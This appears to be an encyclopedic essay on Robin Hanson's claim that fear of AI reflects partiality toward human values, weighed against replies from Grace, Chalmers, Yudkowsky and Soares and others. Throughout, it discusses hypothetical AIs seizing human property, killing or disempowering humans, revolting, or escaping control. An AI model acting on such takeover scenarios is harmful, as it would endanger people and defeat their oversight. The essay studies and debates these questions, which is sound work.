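# Robin Hanson's charge that fear of AI is partiality toward human values

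## Law before shared values: Hanson's first arguments, 2009 to 2013

The economist Robin Hanson argues that people who fear artificial intelligence (AI) because its values may differ from theirs are showing an old human bias against outsiders. He adds that they are blaming AI for a change that would happen without it, because humanity's descendants would come to hold values strange to us.

Hanson's charge combines three separate claims. The first is psychological, that the fear comes largely from distrust of those who are not one's own. The second is about the future, that values will change a great deal with or without AI. The third is ethical, that it is hard to justify favouring humans merely because they are one's own kind. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others. Hanson only outlines them in his early writings on the subject, from 2009 to 2013, where he mainly makes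 the more practical argument that good law will protect humans from powerful AIs better than shared values will.

Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to a biographical note in Reason. In the late 2000s he shared the blog Overcoming Bias with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the best-known early voice for the worry that Hanson criticises. In late 2008 the two argued there at length about "foom", a scenario in which one AI improves itself very fast and overpowers everyone else. Their posts from that exchange fill a book, and they debated again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky took foom very seriously, while Hanson expected AI to develop within a large economy, among many competing firms and machines. His case for law relies on that expectation, since someone must be strong enough to enforce the law.

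*AI risk worry* is the view that advanced AI may kill or disempower humans, or fill the future with things of no value. Its stock example is the *paperclipper*, an AI whose only goal is something worthless to us, such as making more paperclips. People who hold this view usually call for *alignment*, which means making an AI's goals and behaviour fit what its makers or humanity want. *Partiality* means favouring one's own side because it is one's own, beyond what its other features justify. *Othering* means treating a group as alien, uniform and threatening because it is not one's own.

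### The case for law

In October 2009 Hanson asked the undergraduates in his law and economics class what sort of robots, by which he meant AIs and computers in general, they would want in the future. Most wanted weak robots that were short, stupid, short-lived, easy to kill, and without values of their own. He then asked what should happen if he chose to become a robot himself, and the students said he should lose all human privileges. In a post about this on Overcoming Bias, *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson remarked that feeling against robots seemed even stronger than feeling against immigrants, a comparison that stayed with him. One class's answers are weak evidence about human psychology.

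He had also just attended a workshop after the Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of superhuman AI. The two dozen experts at the workshop did not mind robots having high status and vast abilities, but they mostly agreed that it was very important for robots to have the right values. Hanson thought that they too were focusing on the wrong thing.

Suppose, Hanson wrote, that you had to leave your country and choose another. You would want people you already know and like, employers who value your skills, cheap goods that suit you, and safety from theft and murder. You would not look for a country whose people were stupid and sickly, or consult the World Values Survey, an international poll of beliefs and attitudes, to find people who answer its questions as you do. He thought much the same applied to deciding whom to let into your own country. Capable, law-abiding immigrants make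 good partners, and keeping newcomers weak in order to stand above them only makes the country as a whole worse off.

Hanson acknowledged that values would matter a little. Immigrants might vote to overturn the law under which you prosper, or become unhappy enough to revolt. They may crowd your trails if they love hiking, and local shops will stock more of the food you like if they share your taste. He expected such effects to be small compared with peace and productivity.

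He then applied this to robots in two eras. While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, he argued, humans should want them to be as able and peaceful as possible, because able robots make better trading partners. What robots want hardly matters if they get it mainly through trade. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will have little labour worth selling. Hanson compared them to people choosing a country to retire in, who will live off their property and need neighbours who respect it. In a rich enough universe, he thought, even modest property would let humans live comfortably, though only as marginal onlookers.

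The second half of this depends on a condition Hanson stated in passing, that the same law must settle both disputes among robots and disputes between robots and humans. He seems to think robots would then have a selfish reason to uphold human property rights, because the same law would protect their own. They would have no such reason to keep a special law protecting humans, since they could drop it without losing any protection themselves.

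An invented example shows how much depends on whether robots respect property. Suppose the world economy produces 100 units a year, all owned by humans. It then grows a thousandfold, to 100,000 units, while the human share shrinks to 1 per cent. If robots respect property, humans receive 1,000 units a year, ten times their original income. Even a share of 0.1 per cent would leave them no poorer. If robots stop respecting property, humans receive nothing, however large the economy is. Hanson's point is that neither result depends on the robots' tastes. But the property has to stay secure for a very long time. With a 1 per cent chance of expropriation each year, humans would have only about a 37 per cent chance of still holding their share after a century.

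Readers soon raised objections to the post. One commenter asked why engineers who can build robots to obey the law should stop there, since they could presumably build in other values too. Hanson's position has an answer if robots obey the law because of incentives, as a thief does when the police are near, but not if lawfulness has to be part of their design. Another commenter thought the real danger was a single power coming to dominate all others, in which case a law is only as good as its means of keeping power dispersed. A blogger replied on 21 October 2009, in *Just whose side are you on, robo-traitor?*, that "a race of perfectly lawful robots would be more than we could bear", since both justice and logic can be cruel. Human law works partly because the people who apply it bend it, as they might for a retiree who falls behind on a payment.

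### When would stronger AIs keep the law?

Katja Grace, who runs the forecasting project AI Impacts, examined Hanson's argument more closely in two replies and partly agreed with him.

Grace distinguished between wanting the same things as someone else and wanting that person to have what they enjoy, which she thought Hanson had blurred. Two strangers may both love croquet, but if each only wants to play it himself, their shared taste helps neither of them. She agreed with Hanson that this kind of agreement is worth little, but people worried about AI risk want an AI that wants *you* to have what you enjoy. In principle, Grace wrote, that would be far better than trade, because you would gain much more from a world economy that wanted above all to please you than you do from trading with the existing one. The analogy with choosing a country leaves out this possibility, because no country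 people can choose has ever felt that way about its immigrants.

Grace nevertheless expected people to rely more on law than on shared values in practice, because it is much easier to check whether an agent keeps a simple rule than whether it has certain values. You cannot predict what a mind cleverer than yours would do if it had those values, so you cannot easily tell from its behaviour whether it has them. People already treat organisations this way. A company asked to make red paint cheaply may foul the river, because the buyers paid for only one of the things they care about. Inspectors check whether the company's staff got their toilet breaks, without trying to establish whether its policy on breaks is optimal by some agreed set of values.

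She added that talk of how "we" should give an AI good values obscures the fact that almost everyone will be relying on values somebody else put in. Her conclusion held only if AI improves gradually and no single agent outgrows the whole of human society for a long time, which was the point at issue in the foom dispute. She agreed that if one AI shot far ahead of everybody, its values would be the thing to worry about.

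Grace's other reply addressed the harder question of why much stronger AIs would leave human property alone. She began with a comparison in which V is what a piece of human property is worth to an AI, C is the cost of taking it, and H is the value of whatever the human would produce with it. The AI gains by taking the property when V − C is greater than H. As AI becomes cheaper and more productive, V rises and H does not, so eventually the AI would gain more by killing the owner and taking the property than by leaving the owner alive. That point might come soon after machines overtake human workers.

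This reasoning pictures one AI facing one human, however, which is the situation law exists to change. In Grace's account, law is a standing commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated in a smaller conflict. A strong robot that robs a weak human then faces the combined strength of everyone else, including other robots. Grace found two reasons why the large group would not turn on humans all at once, and both should apply to any agents, however unlike us. First, plotters have to recruit a majority without alerting anyone who would punish them, and the more people they approach, the more likely they are to be discovered. Second, once a majority has plundered one minority, the next plundering is easier to organise, so many members of the winning side would have to fear becoming victims later.

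Two further reasons, compassion and conformity, may be peculiar to humans. If they are the main reasons law works today, its good record among humans is little evidence of how it would work among AIs. Grace tried to separate the causes by looking at groups that many people would not mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities, and certain foreigners at certain times. She thought these groups usually fare much better than they would without law, though she admitted she had not looked into it extensively. But there are many historical cases in which a majority used the law itself to take a minority's property.

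On this analysis, the number of strong parties and how hard it is for them to combine matter more than the weakness of humans. Three agents who hold half the world's power can settle a takeover among themselves, but millions of agents with the same combined share probably cannot. An obvious dividing line is dangerous because everyone can expect everyone else to stop enforcing the law there, without any plotting. Game theorists call a point that people naturally expect each other to choose a Schelling point. Robbing those on the far side of a clear line also sets less of a precedent, since there may be no similar line among the robbers. Grace therefore recommended a great variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, with trade and friendship across the boundary, and warned against separate legal systems.

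This is the best defence of Hanson's condition from these years, but it shows how hard the condition is to meet. The distinction between humans and AIs is very clear. If AIs come to need nothing from humans, they could exclude humans from the law and still have strong reasons to keep it among themselves.

### Robots as foreigners

Hanson restated his view in the spring of 2010 in response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had spoken at the 2009 Singularity Summit and then written a long paper on the subject. Chalmers (2010) warned that a powerful AI with the wrong values would be disastrous by human standards, even if those values were not hostile. If the AI valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, humans could not expect to survive in the long run.

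In his reply, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson called this "an unhealthy obsession with foreigner values" and said it was common among people who know no economics. He could find only three reasons to fear robots, all of them standard reasons to fear foreigners.

In his oldest argument, Hanson treated fear of AI as a form of the fear of strangers. Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people who looked, talked and acted like them, and killing an unexpected stranger on sight was probably prudent. Hanson thought this explained the fear well but justified it poorly, because trade, contract, law and treaties now let very different people live in peace. These methods require that the parties can translate each other's speech and know what behaviour to expect, but not that they share values. Hanson went on to build an evolutionary account of the fear in the 2020s.

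Another reason is that the rich may outbid you. A century ago, someone with a strong heritable love of working with horses could foresee that cars would lower his descendants' relative wages. The horses did worse, and most could not earn enough to cover their upkeep. For many goods only absolute income matters, but prime seaside property is scarce, and wealthy newcomers can price you out of it. Hanson noticed that different values help in this case, because if the newcomers prefer mountains, you keep your view of the sea. He also thought that modest savings now and secure property later could keep many descendants alive.

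Hanson did not dismiss the risks of war and theft. He wrote that nations have become much better at preventing both, chiefly by making commitments and watching one another's key acts, with little help from sympathy. He argued that the sensible response to the remaining risk is to improve those methods. In his view, people should treat robots like foreigners in general, with caution and some expectation of gain, until someone gives a specific, credible reason to fear robots more than other foreigners.

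Commenters took him to mean that robots were harmless, and on 6 April he added the correction "I'm not saying we have nothing to fear from robots". He also did not say that their values make no difference, but he thought that dwelling on the overall difference in values distracts people from worrying effectively. He thought it better to make the division between robots and humans less conspicuous, to live intermingled, and to use the same institutions within each group as between them. This is close to Grace's advice about dividing lines.

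Two years later, Hanson published the argument in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), a journal article on Chalmers's paper. He agreed that mental capacities would increase vastly within centuries. But he argued that the conflicts Chalmers described were the common ones between generations, and that societies could handle them with familiar tools. For instance, the old might pay the young under contract to preserve certain loyalties.

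Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), found two gaps in this argument, both due to the difference in power. Humans may have less to offer AIs than the AIs could gain in other ways, and AIs may have little incentive to respect a legal system that humans made. Whether they respect it will depend on what they want, so even someone who takes Hanson's route must make sure that the AIs' values fall within a suitable range. Chalmers cited encounters between invading and indigenous societies. This example considerably weakens the comparison with foreigners, because both sides were human, with broadly human motives, and treaties still often failed to protect the weaker side. Hanson could reply that the invaders kept one law at home and another for the natives, which his condition forbids. But that condition has to be enforced, and no one was able to enforce it in those cases. Joe Carlsmith,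 a philosopher whose 2024 essays answer Hanson at length, has a similar doubt about legal incentives.

Some people who share much of the worry about AI risk have since also argued that law shapes how AIs will treat humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) assume that human-level AIs will by default pursue goals that humans do not want, and that this could end in catastrophic violence. They argue that existing law makes the danger worse. Salib explained why in the AXRP podcast episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). Today's law treats AI systems as property, and he thinks it would be safer to give sufficiently capable ones a small set of private-law rights. An AI that cannot own anything has no property for the law to protect, so Hanson's recommendation of a law common to humans and AIs would require legal reform.

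### AIs as descendants

In 2012 Hanson drew a second comparison for AIs, in response to *Intelligence Explosion* (2013), a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two writers on AI risk. The chapter and his short reply appeared together in the anthology *Singularity Hypotheses*. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that machines much more intelligent than humans would surpass us in manufacturing, science and strategy, and that such a machine may destroy humans and what they value as a side effect of pursuing something else. They favoured working out, before anyone builds a self-improving AI, how to give it a stable and desirable utility function, a rule that scores outcomes so that the AI prefers those with higher scores.

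Hanson answered that very little of this concerned AI. He listed three long historical trends. Humanity's total power and capacity have kept growing. That growth has sped up in big jumps, from primates to humans, to farming, to industry. Values have also changed, and faster when capacity changed faster. If people live as long as before or longer while these changes accelerate, each person will see more change in a lifetime, and the old will share the world with younger people who are more powerful and whose values they dislike.

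Hanson quoted Muehlhauser and Salamon's warning but replaced "machines" and "AI" with "descendants". He uses that word for all later minds that inherit our genes, culture or mental traits, including AIs. In the altered version, a descendant may incidentally destroy the things we value unless someone programs it to preserve those things. The warning then resembles what every ageing generation has felt about the young, and parents have always responded by trying to pass on their values, with modest success.

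The wording Hanson quoted, presumably from an early draft, differs from the printed chapter in a way that bears on the question of law. In the version Hanson quoted, humans cannot negotiate because they can offer nothing that their successors could not produce better. Economists usually answer that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. In print, Muehlhauser and Salamon say instead that humans would be no more able to negotiate with such machines than chimpanzees or dolphins are with humans. The economists' answer does not rebut this version, because it does not help a party that cannot bargain at all.

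Hanson called their remedy value totalitarianism. Political totalitarians control society in detail to prevent unwanted political change, and will give up economic growth to do it. "Value totalitarians", by analogy, want thorough control over everything that affects values, and would hold back growth in capacity until they had it. He doubted that the plan could work, because it needs AIs with a transparent design to come early and be efficient, and it needs either every team in the world to choose good values or the first successful team to choose them and then stop all the others. Even if that were feasible, the concentration of power would worry him. He also recalled how people recoil from children so thoroughly indoctrinated that they can no longer question their beliefs. Still, he conceded that value totalitarianism "deserves to be among the range of responses considered".

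The point about power does not depend on the loaded label. Anyone who wants to guarantee the values of all future AIs has to explain who will enforce them.

In a footnote to their chapter about Hanson's article on Chalmers, Muehlhauser and Salamon briefly answered the generational comparison. They argued that earlier handovers between generations never threatened the entire human species with extinction, and that this one might. The person who later reprinted Hanson's reply on the forum LessWrong, under the title *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”*, gave a fuller answer. The poster wrote that calling a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child would imply nothing about how to treat it, so anyone who wants to apply the attitudes that suit real descendants to AIs has to argue that AIs resemble descendants in the ways that matter.

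The poster also rejected the comparison with indoctrination. Suppose one method of building AI yields a friendly system and an easier method yields an unfriendly one. Choosing the friendly method is no more indoctrination than choosing the easier one, because either choice shapes the AI's values just as much. Unlike a child, who is born with a nature that parents can respect or override, an AI has no nature until its builders have made their choices.

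Hanson had said that Muehlhauser and Salamon seemed wary even of emulations, which are copies of particular human brains running on computers. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought he had misread them and that they meant only AIs loosely inspired by the brain. But Hanson was right, because their printed chapter lists whole brain emulations first among the systems that may have no clear place to specify desirable goals. Their worry therefore extended beyond alien machines to minds that almost anyone would count as heirs.

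Another commenter granted that human generations differ in their values, but objected that the young do not typically have both the power to exterminate their elders and the desire, or the lack of inhibition, to do it. If Hanson thinks that AIs would differ from us no more than children differ from their parents, he is making a prediction, and calling AIs "descendants" does not support it. He could also defend the comparison by showing that human heirs, left to themselves, might drift as far from us as an AI would, which is the argument he took up in 2023.

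## Would human values last without AI? The argument from cultural change, 2023 to 2025

In April 2023, Hanson published a short post on Overcoming Bias called *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear*. The title is a claim about psychology, but most of the post argues that human descendants would come to differ greatly from us even if nobody ever built a powerful AI. Hanson starts from three assumptions.

1. Humans are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have documented in detail.
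2. Cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change.
3. The worldwide pace of technological and economic change will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If all three hold, our descendants will probably soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour. In the language of AI risk, they will be unaligned. If this happens soon enough, people alive today will share the world with them, come into conflict with them, and be the weaker side.

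Some arithmetic shows how much the third assumption adds. Hanson estimates that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so it doubles twice in the 30 years that might separate a parent from a child. At fifty times the pace, it would double every 0.3 years, or about 100 times in those 30. At today's pace, 100 doublings would take 1,500 years. If values change in step with the economy, the values of parents and children would then differ as much as ours do from those of people 1,500 years in our future.

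Growth like that could hardly last a whole generation. A hundred doublings would multiply the economy by about 10<sup>30</sup>, and if energy use grew in proportion, it would exceed the sun's total output after about thirteen years. But Hanson's argument requires only a short burst. Ten years at fifty times the present pace would still bring about 33 doublings, or 500 years of change at today's rate, and many people would live through all of it.

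A fiftyfold jump would also have precedents. Hanson said in a 2023 conversation that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years as of 20,000 years ago, and about every thousand years until a few centuries ago. On those figures, growth sped up about 250 times and then nearly 70 times. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply to another of his posts, quotes him as expecting a similar transition within the next few centuries, after which the economy may double every few months.

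The assumption that cultural change speeds up as much as economic growth does is harder to defend. There is no unit for measuring change in values, so nobody can say whether values have changed seventy times faster since the Industrial Revolution. Values also change partly because the young replace the old, at a rate that depends on how long people live. To the extent that values change this way, a faster economy would speed up the change less than proportionally.

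It is also unclear who would run an economy that doubles every four months without AI, since people take two decades to grow up. The obvious candidates in Hanson's work are emulations, the copies of human brains whose future he described in *The Age of Em*. He repeated the exercise the following month in *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI*, asking readers to suppose that humanity somehow prevents, forever, any AI that might take control. The quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson told him he found such a world hard to picture, because technology seems to lead towards computers that do more and more. If Aaronson is right, we can use "the future without AI" as a thought experiment about values, but we learn little from it about what would happen.

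### What the comparison with foom leaves out

Hanson compared this future with foom, the fear his Twitter followers mentioned most, and granted three differences. First, the descendants in foom come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, but he doubted this could matter much. Second, change comes much faster in foom, a speed he thought implausible. Third, foom is less likely to preserve the property of obsolete humans, because a single AI takes over instead of a whole world changing together.

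The last of these is a substantial concession, because secure property was the protection he had been recommending since 2009. He offered little comfort about the alternative either, writing that older minds might hope to retire on their investments, but that this is far from assured if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years bring now. In an essay for Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he added that, with or without AI, any coalition with a temporary majority of force might kill everyone else and take their assets, as working adults could do to retirees.

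A reader of the April post noticed that its list of differences leaves out the death of every human being. If working adults killed the retirees, humans would still inhabit the world, and many of them would be the victims' children. Hanson comes closest to answering this in a note he added to the post. He wrote that anyone who thinks AIs would be much less aligned than human descendants must also think those descendants far less likely to kill earlier generations, even when culture changes much faster. He asked readers how sure they were of that. One can be fairly sure about ordinary human families, because the earlier generation includes the killers' own parents, but less sure about emulations that have gone through many fast generations of their own.

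Hanson himself worried that people would see the future coming and stop it. In four decades among futurists, he had watched vaguely optimistic audiences turn against the future as soon as someone described it in plausible detail. He thought most people in the past would have voted against most of the changes that followed, had they understood them. Fifty years ago the public saw a future of nuclear energy unusually vividly and in effect voted against it, and it has since done something similar with human genetic engineering. If change has been good on the whole, that is partly because people did not foresee it. He feared that voters who had glimpsed the future through ChatGPT would stop this change, then the next big one, until progress ended.

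Someone persuaded by this part of the argument that the whole future is alarming could easily come to fear the rest of it more, instead of fearing AI less. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, told Hanson that he already believed the things Mowshowitz usually has to persuade people of, and that most people who believed them would oppose AI. Hanson agreed, and said they would oppose all change. In his Quillette essay, he allowed that a central power to control change worldwide might be worth considering, though he insisted that AI was not the fundamental problem.

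### Is there a human core?

Hanson recorded more than a dozen conversations about AI risk that spring. Frank Lantz, who designed the game *Universal Paperclips*, condensed and paraphrased three of them in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Much of the argument in those three is about whether human values have changed as much as Hanson thinks.

Katja Grace, whose earlier replies to Hanson dealt with law, suspected that core human values, such as the experience of happiness, have stayed much the same. She distinguished these from instrumental values, which people hold as means to something else. She would not mind coming to enjoy different foods, for example, but she would mind no longer valuing having food she enjoys. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He also doubted that people can tell their core values from the rest. He argued that people do not know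 whether they want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits, so they cannot easily judge whether an AI wants things for the right reasons.

Hanson then asked how abstractly we should describe a value when judging whether it has survived. You might accept the loss of a favourite song if people still like hip hop, the loss of hip hop if they still like music, and the loss of music if they still enjoy something complex, difficult and expressive. He could find no principle for where to stop. Grace replied that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value.

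Hanson's question is a good one, but it also raises a problem for his own account of history. Human values have changed enormously if they are described concretely, as attitudes to marriage, gods, elders or war, but much less if they are described as love of one's children, enjoyment of company or dislike of pain. So "values have always changed greatly" is true only at some levels of description, and Grace can accept it at those levels while worrying about a loss at a more general one. Her example was a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger grows, with nobody there to enjoy it, which is unlike any past human culture.

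Hanson thought conscious experience would be cheap to keep, because customers who care about it would pay for AIs that have it. Grace was not sure they would care, and thought people might even prefer household servants without it. Nearly three years later, in *AI is Acceleration* (2026), Hanson treated the possible loss of consciousness as a worry about the future in general, since people who keep modifying their bodies and brains also run some risk of losing it.

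Mowshowitz would not be delighted if someone offered him a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, but he would be mostly fine with it, and he thought the same of most past civilisations. He attributed this consistency to the way biological humans work, so he did not extend it to an arbitrary AI. He thought most possible rearrangements of the world's atoms would be bad. Hanson pointed to attitudes that moderns have dropped or weakened, including worship of the old gods, respect for lineage and deference to elders. Mowshowitz thought many of those attitudes had served prosperity and social order, and that people would have given them up once they no longer did. Carlsmith takes up the question of whether the ancients would approve of us.

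The two also disagreed about whether people can keep up with change. Mowshowitz thought our ability to adapt was already borderline. Hanson thought the economy could double every year and we would still be adapting. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said whoever the dominant actors in the economy are. By that definition, society could adapt even if everyone now living fell behind.

Hanson stated the underlying dispute most clearly in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, his May 2023 summary of the conversations. People who worry more about AI tend to expect a human core to keep our biological descendants within bounds. Hanson expected no unchangeable core to limit them much, and he listed genetic engineering and mind-reading among the technologies that will make people easier to change. Shared biology is a weaker guarantee once people can edit it. But while they mostly leave it alone, it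 does seem to limit human values, and nothing automatically limits an AI's values in the same way. Past cultural change, however large, all happened within those biological limits.

### How far AI values could range

Hanson's case therefore depends on AIs starting out close to us. He expected this because, as he wrote in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), his second Quillette essay that year, people are giving AIs human tendencies so that AIs can share the human world. He named awe, laughter, love, friendship, markets, law and democracy among others, and expected AIs to pass them on to the AIs they build. He told Grace that this resembles how we raise children, who acquire our values under pressure to act as if they had them. He also said that ChatGPT cares about Star Trek versus Star Wars, and Grace replied that it could briefly pretend to care.

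Commercial pressure rewards AIs for acting as though they share human values, but the two sides disagree about whether AIs come to hold those values. Hanson's two arguments are also in some tension. If culture is so changeable that our human descendants could end up valuing almost anything, then the values an AI inherits from our culture are not very secure either. Hanson accepts this for the long run. He expects AI values to drift along with human ones while AIs are a minority of the economy, and with less human influence once AIs dominate it.

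Lantz thought people worried about AI could answer that they fear catastrophes more than drift. Some sets of values may be traps that a civilisation can enter but never leave, and people have reason to avoid these whatever values their descendants end up with. He called them "rocks in front of our canoe, not distant shores". He also noted that a world government that forbids expansion into space, which Hanson himself dreads, is a trap of the same kind.

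### Does the case against AI prove too much?

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Hanson read it on publication day and replied in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025).

He paraphrased the book's case as two arguments. The first is that you can predict little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from how selection or training produced it. Nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. So nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful, and most of what they could want would lead them to kill us. The second argument is that joyful or otherwise valuable states of mind are rare among possible minds, so training is unlikely to produce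 them.

Hanson objected that this proves "way too much", because the same reasoning condemns any descendants whom selection or training has changed. If we divide all future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", we cannot predict what they will want, and they will be stronger. By this logic, they will kill us, so we must prevent them from existing. He added that since neither group will be happy anyway, it is hard to see why anyone should mind.

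The passages Hanson quotes from the book support part of his paraphrase. Yudkowsky and Soares do say that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict" and very unlikely to match ours, however anyone trains it. But Hanson leaves out some limits they put on the claim. They are writing about AIs made by "any method remotely resembling the current methods", and they expect those AIs to have minds almost wholly unlike anything "that humans evolved and then further developed by way of culture". They also think a machine could feel joy if people carefully crafted it to.

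These limits weaken the charge considerably. After thousands of generations, we know from experience roughly what human children turn out to want, even though nobody could have derived human tastes from the theory of natural selection. We have no such record for superhuman AIs. Hanson could fairly reply that the human record covers only past conditions, and that his fiftyfold acceleration would take human descendants far outside them. That would justify some worry about those descendants, but their values would still be less uncertain than those of a new kind of mind.

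Some people Hanson spoke to gave narrower reasons for treating AI differently, one being that AI might change faster. Hanson replied that human values will also change fast as culture changes, and that "I'm not sure why I should care about clock time", as opposed to the rate of events that the key creatures experience. But if those creatures are AIs that think much faster than we do, a change that is gradual for them could be over before humans can respond. Aaronson had similarly argued in 2023 that people accept small changes in each generation but fear an abrupt takeover, partly because it leaves them so little chance to influence what replaces them.

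The other reason was that human desires are less pliable than an AI's. Hanson thought the difference was much smaller, because culture makes humans quite pliable. He later added that Yudkowsky and Soares probably see changes in human values as minor because they think culture matters much less than DNA. Hanson had the same disagreement with Mowshowitz, and it remains unresolved.

Hanson also doubts three claims he finds in the book. He thinks joy and happiness are probably common among minds. He thinks past selection or training lets you predict something, though the claim he rejects, that it lets you predict "nothing at all", is stronger than the wording he quotes. And he thinks our influence need not all come early, since people might spend a long time watching how AIs behave and rewarding what they like.

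Vasco Grilo reposted Hanson's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, and two commenters discussed prediction. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream or sucralose was predictable because any mind with limited resources needs detectors for useful subgoals, such as finding energy-rich food. Those detectors check only a few features, so something new with those features will set them off. If developers can foresee such failures in AI, they could prevent them or keep the systems away from the inputs that cause them, much as governments ban highly addictive drugs.

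Erich Grunewald thought Lieder's model worked for simple cases but failed for the peacock's tail, or for poetry, chess, comedy and monasticism. With it, an engineer may be able to predict that training will go wrong somewhere, but not where, which is little help. Grunewald seems to have the stronger argument, because a developer worried about a powerful AI needs to know about its strangest goals as well as its most likely ones. Still, if Lieder is even partly right, the results of training are at least somewhat predictable.

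Grilo supported Hanson's point about continuing influence with the philosopher Maarten Boudry's comparison of AI development to dog breeding. Breeders have made most dogs meek by controlling which ones reproduce, and people still decide which AIs to develop and release. But Boudry himself defines an animal that escapes this control as feral, and worries about AI risk are largely about what happens after an escape.

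A commenter on Hanson's original post compared value drift to random changes in an engine's blueprint. Knowledgeable engineers can change an engine without ruining it, and minds that love fun can deliberately make other minds that love fun, but random changes will break the engine. On this view, one can condemn unguided change without condemning all change. But the comparison applies to humans only if they have been steering how their values change, and Hanson thinks they mostly have not. In his 2023 summary, he said reason played only a modest part in past changes of value, and nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming should replace foraging. If he is right, human values have already survived a great deal of unguided change, perhaps because human biology kept some of them in place.

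Hanson kept to his view in *AI is Acceleration*, where he wrote that most of the issues people have with AI are issues with the future, which AI may only bring sooner. He repeated his point from 2012 that descendants change their values and become more powerful than their ancestors, and he expects AIs to do the same. He concluded that it is more useful to think about the future in general than about AI in particular. But if AI brings these changes within the lifetimes of people now living, they have less time to prepare for AI than for any other part of the future.

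## Why Hanson calls the fear partiality: the evolutionary explanation, 2023 to 2026

People fear AI in particular, even if human descendants would also become strange and powerful. Hanson thinks this is because they treat AIs as outsiders, and he opened his first Quillette essay with this explanation in April 2023. He wrote that people who share a fear often rally by calling its source dangerously different from "us", and that they have long marked out groups in this way for suspicion, exclusion or domination. Most people now say they disapprove of such othering, even of animals, but he saw the othering of AIs becoming respectable.

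Hanson gave two causes: some people recoil from the idea of a metal mind, and others fear change, especially because nobody knows what future AIs will be like. He also thought that othering does harm, because a group that unites against outsiders gives up the gains from trade that he had stressed since 2009. If fear led humans to enslave AIs that could resent it, the AIs might revolt. He thought freeing them would cost little, because AIs would multiply so easily that competition would hold their wages near subsistence.

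In 2010 Hanson had traced the fear to our ancestors' distrust of strangers. A month after the essay, he offered a fuller evolutionary account.

### Fertile and infertile factions

Hanson set out this argument in *Fertile Factions*, a May 2023 post. The argument relies on *memes*, which are pieces of culture that people copy from one another.

1. People favour their own factions, such as their nation, religion or profession, more than their personal gains justify. They do it in elections, in office politics and when promoting standards such as languages.
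2. Evolution can reward this habit when a faction is "fertile", which means that its members tend to carry more of your genes or memes than other people do.
3. Evolution probably produced many separate habits of favouring particular fertile factions. People then generalised them into one simple habit of favouring whoever resembles them. Hanson compares this with the sex drive, which evolved through fertile sex but extends to many kinds that cannot produce children.
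4. The simple habit also makes people loyal to infertile factions, which cannot repay them in genes or memes.
5. Humans against AIs is an infertile faction. AIs could hold our memes, share mental features such as laughter, loyalty and creativity, and join our religions, nations and fandoms, so they would count as our descendants.
6. The urge to side with humans against AIs is therefore probably a by-product, and people who know this can ask whether they want to act on it.

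Biologists describe the second step with a formula called Hamilton's rule. A gene for helping others spreads when *rB* > *C*, where *C* is the helper's reproductive loss, *B* is the recipient's reproductive gain, and *r* measures how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. Because *r* is above zero in a fertile faction but zero in an infertile one, a gene for helping an infertile faction at any reproductive loss to the helper can't spread, however large the gain to the recipient.

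Hanson's simplest example of an infertile faction is a generation that promotes itself at the expense of later ones, because those later generations carry its genes and memes too. Gender is another example, because every child has one mother and one father, so men as a group cannot gain a larger share of the next generation's parentage. He also thought introverts could not gain by promoting introversion if personality types persist because each does better when it is rarer.

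In a further example, closer to AI, some people on Earth campaign to stop anyone from leaving because they fear that settlers in space will one day outgrow them and leave Earth an economic backwater. The settlers would be descendants of people on Earth. If you care about the future share of your own genes and memes, the ban helps you only if your descendants would be worse than average at using the chance to leave. Similarly, Hanson thinks opposing AI could make evolutionary sense only for people who expect to pass on less to AIs than others will.

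The other example is mirror life. Many biological molecules could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life on Earth generally uses only one, and mirror life would use the other. Hanson imagines parents who want mirror children because ordinary diseases could not infect them, although they would need special food. He regards a faction opposed to such children as infertile too. But immunity to ordinary predators and parasites would also make an escaped mirror microbe hard to stop, so someone could oppose mirror life without having anything against mirror people. Opposition to AI can likewise rest on concern about the danger.

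The comparison with space also leaves out that settlers would carry human DNA and AIs would not, so by Hanson's own definition humanity is a fertile faction with respect to DNA. He answered this in his second Quillette essay by defining "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your and your descendants' behaviour. For at least ten thousand years, he wrote, most human genes in this sense have been cultural. The argument then depends on AIs keeping human culture. As a commenter on *Fertile Factions* pointed out, if artificial minds were completely alien in their memes and mental features, supporting them would mean the end of ours.

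Hanson also allowed in that essay that once people live both on Earth and in space, it might make sense for each group to promote its own side. By the same reasoning, the evolutionary argument applies to whether to create AIs as independent rivals, but gives much less guidance about how to treat them once they exist.

Another commenter challenged the fourth step by suggesting that people who support their own groups show others that they would be good allies. If so, evolution could have favored loyalty to any kind of group, even one whose members share no more of their genes than outsiders do, because loyal people attract friends. Loyalty to humanity would then have a function, and Hanson could not call it a mere side effect of other loyalties.

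### A fear that misfires

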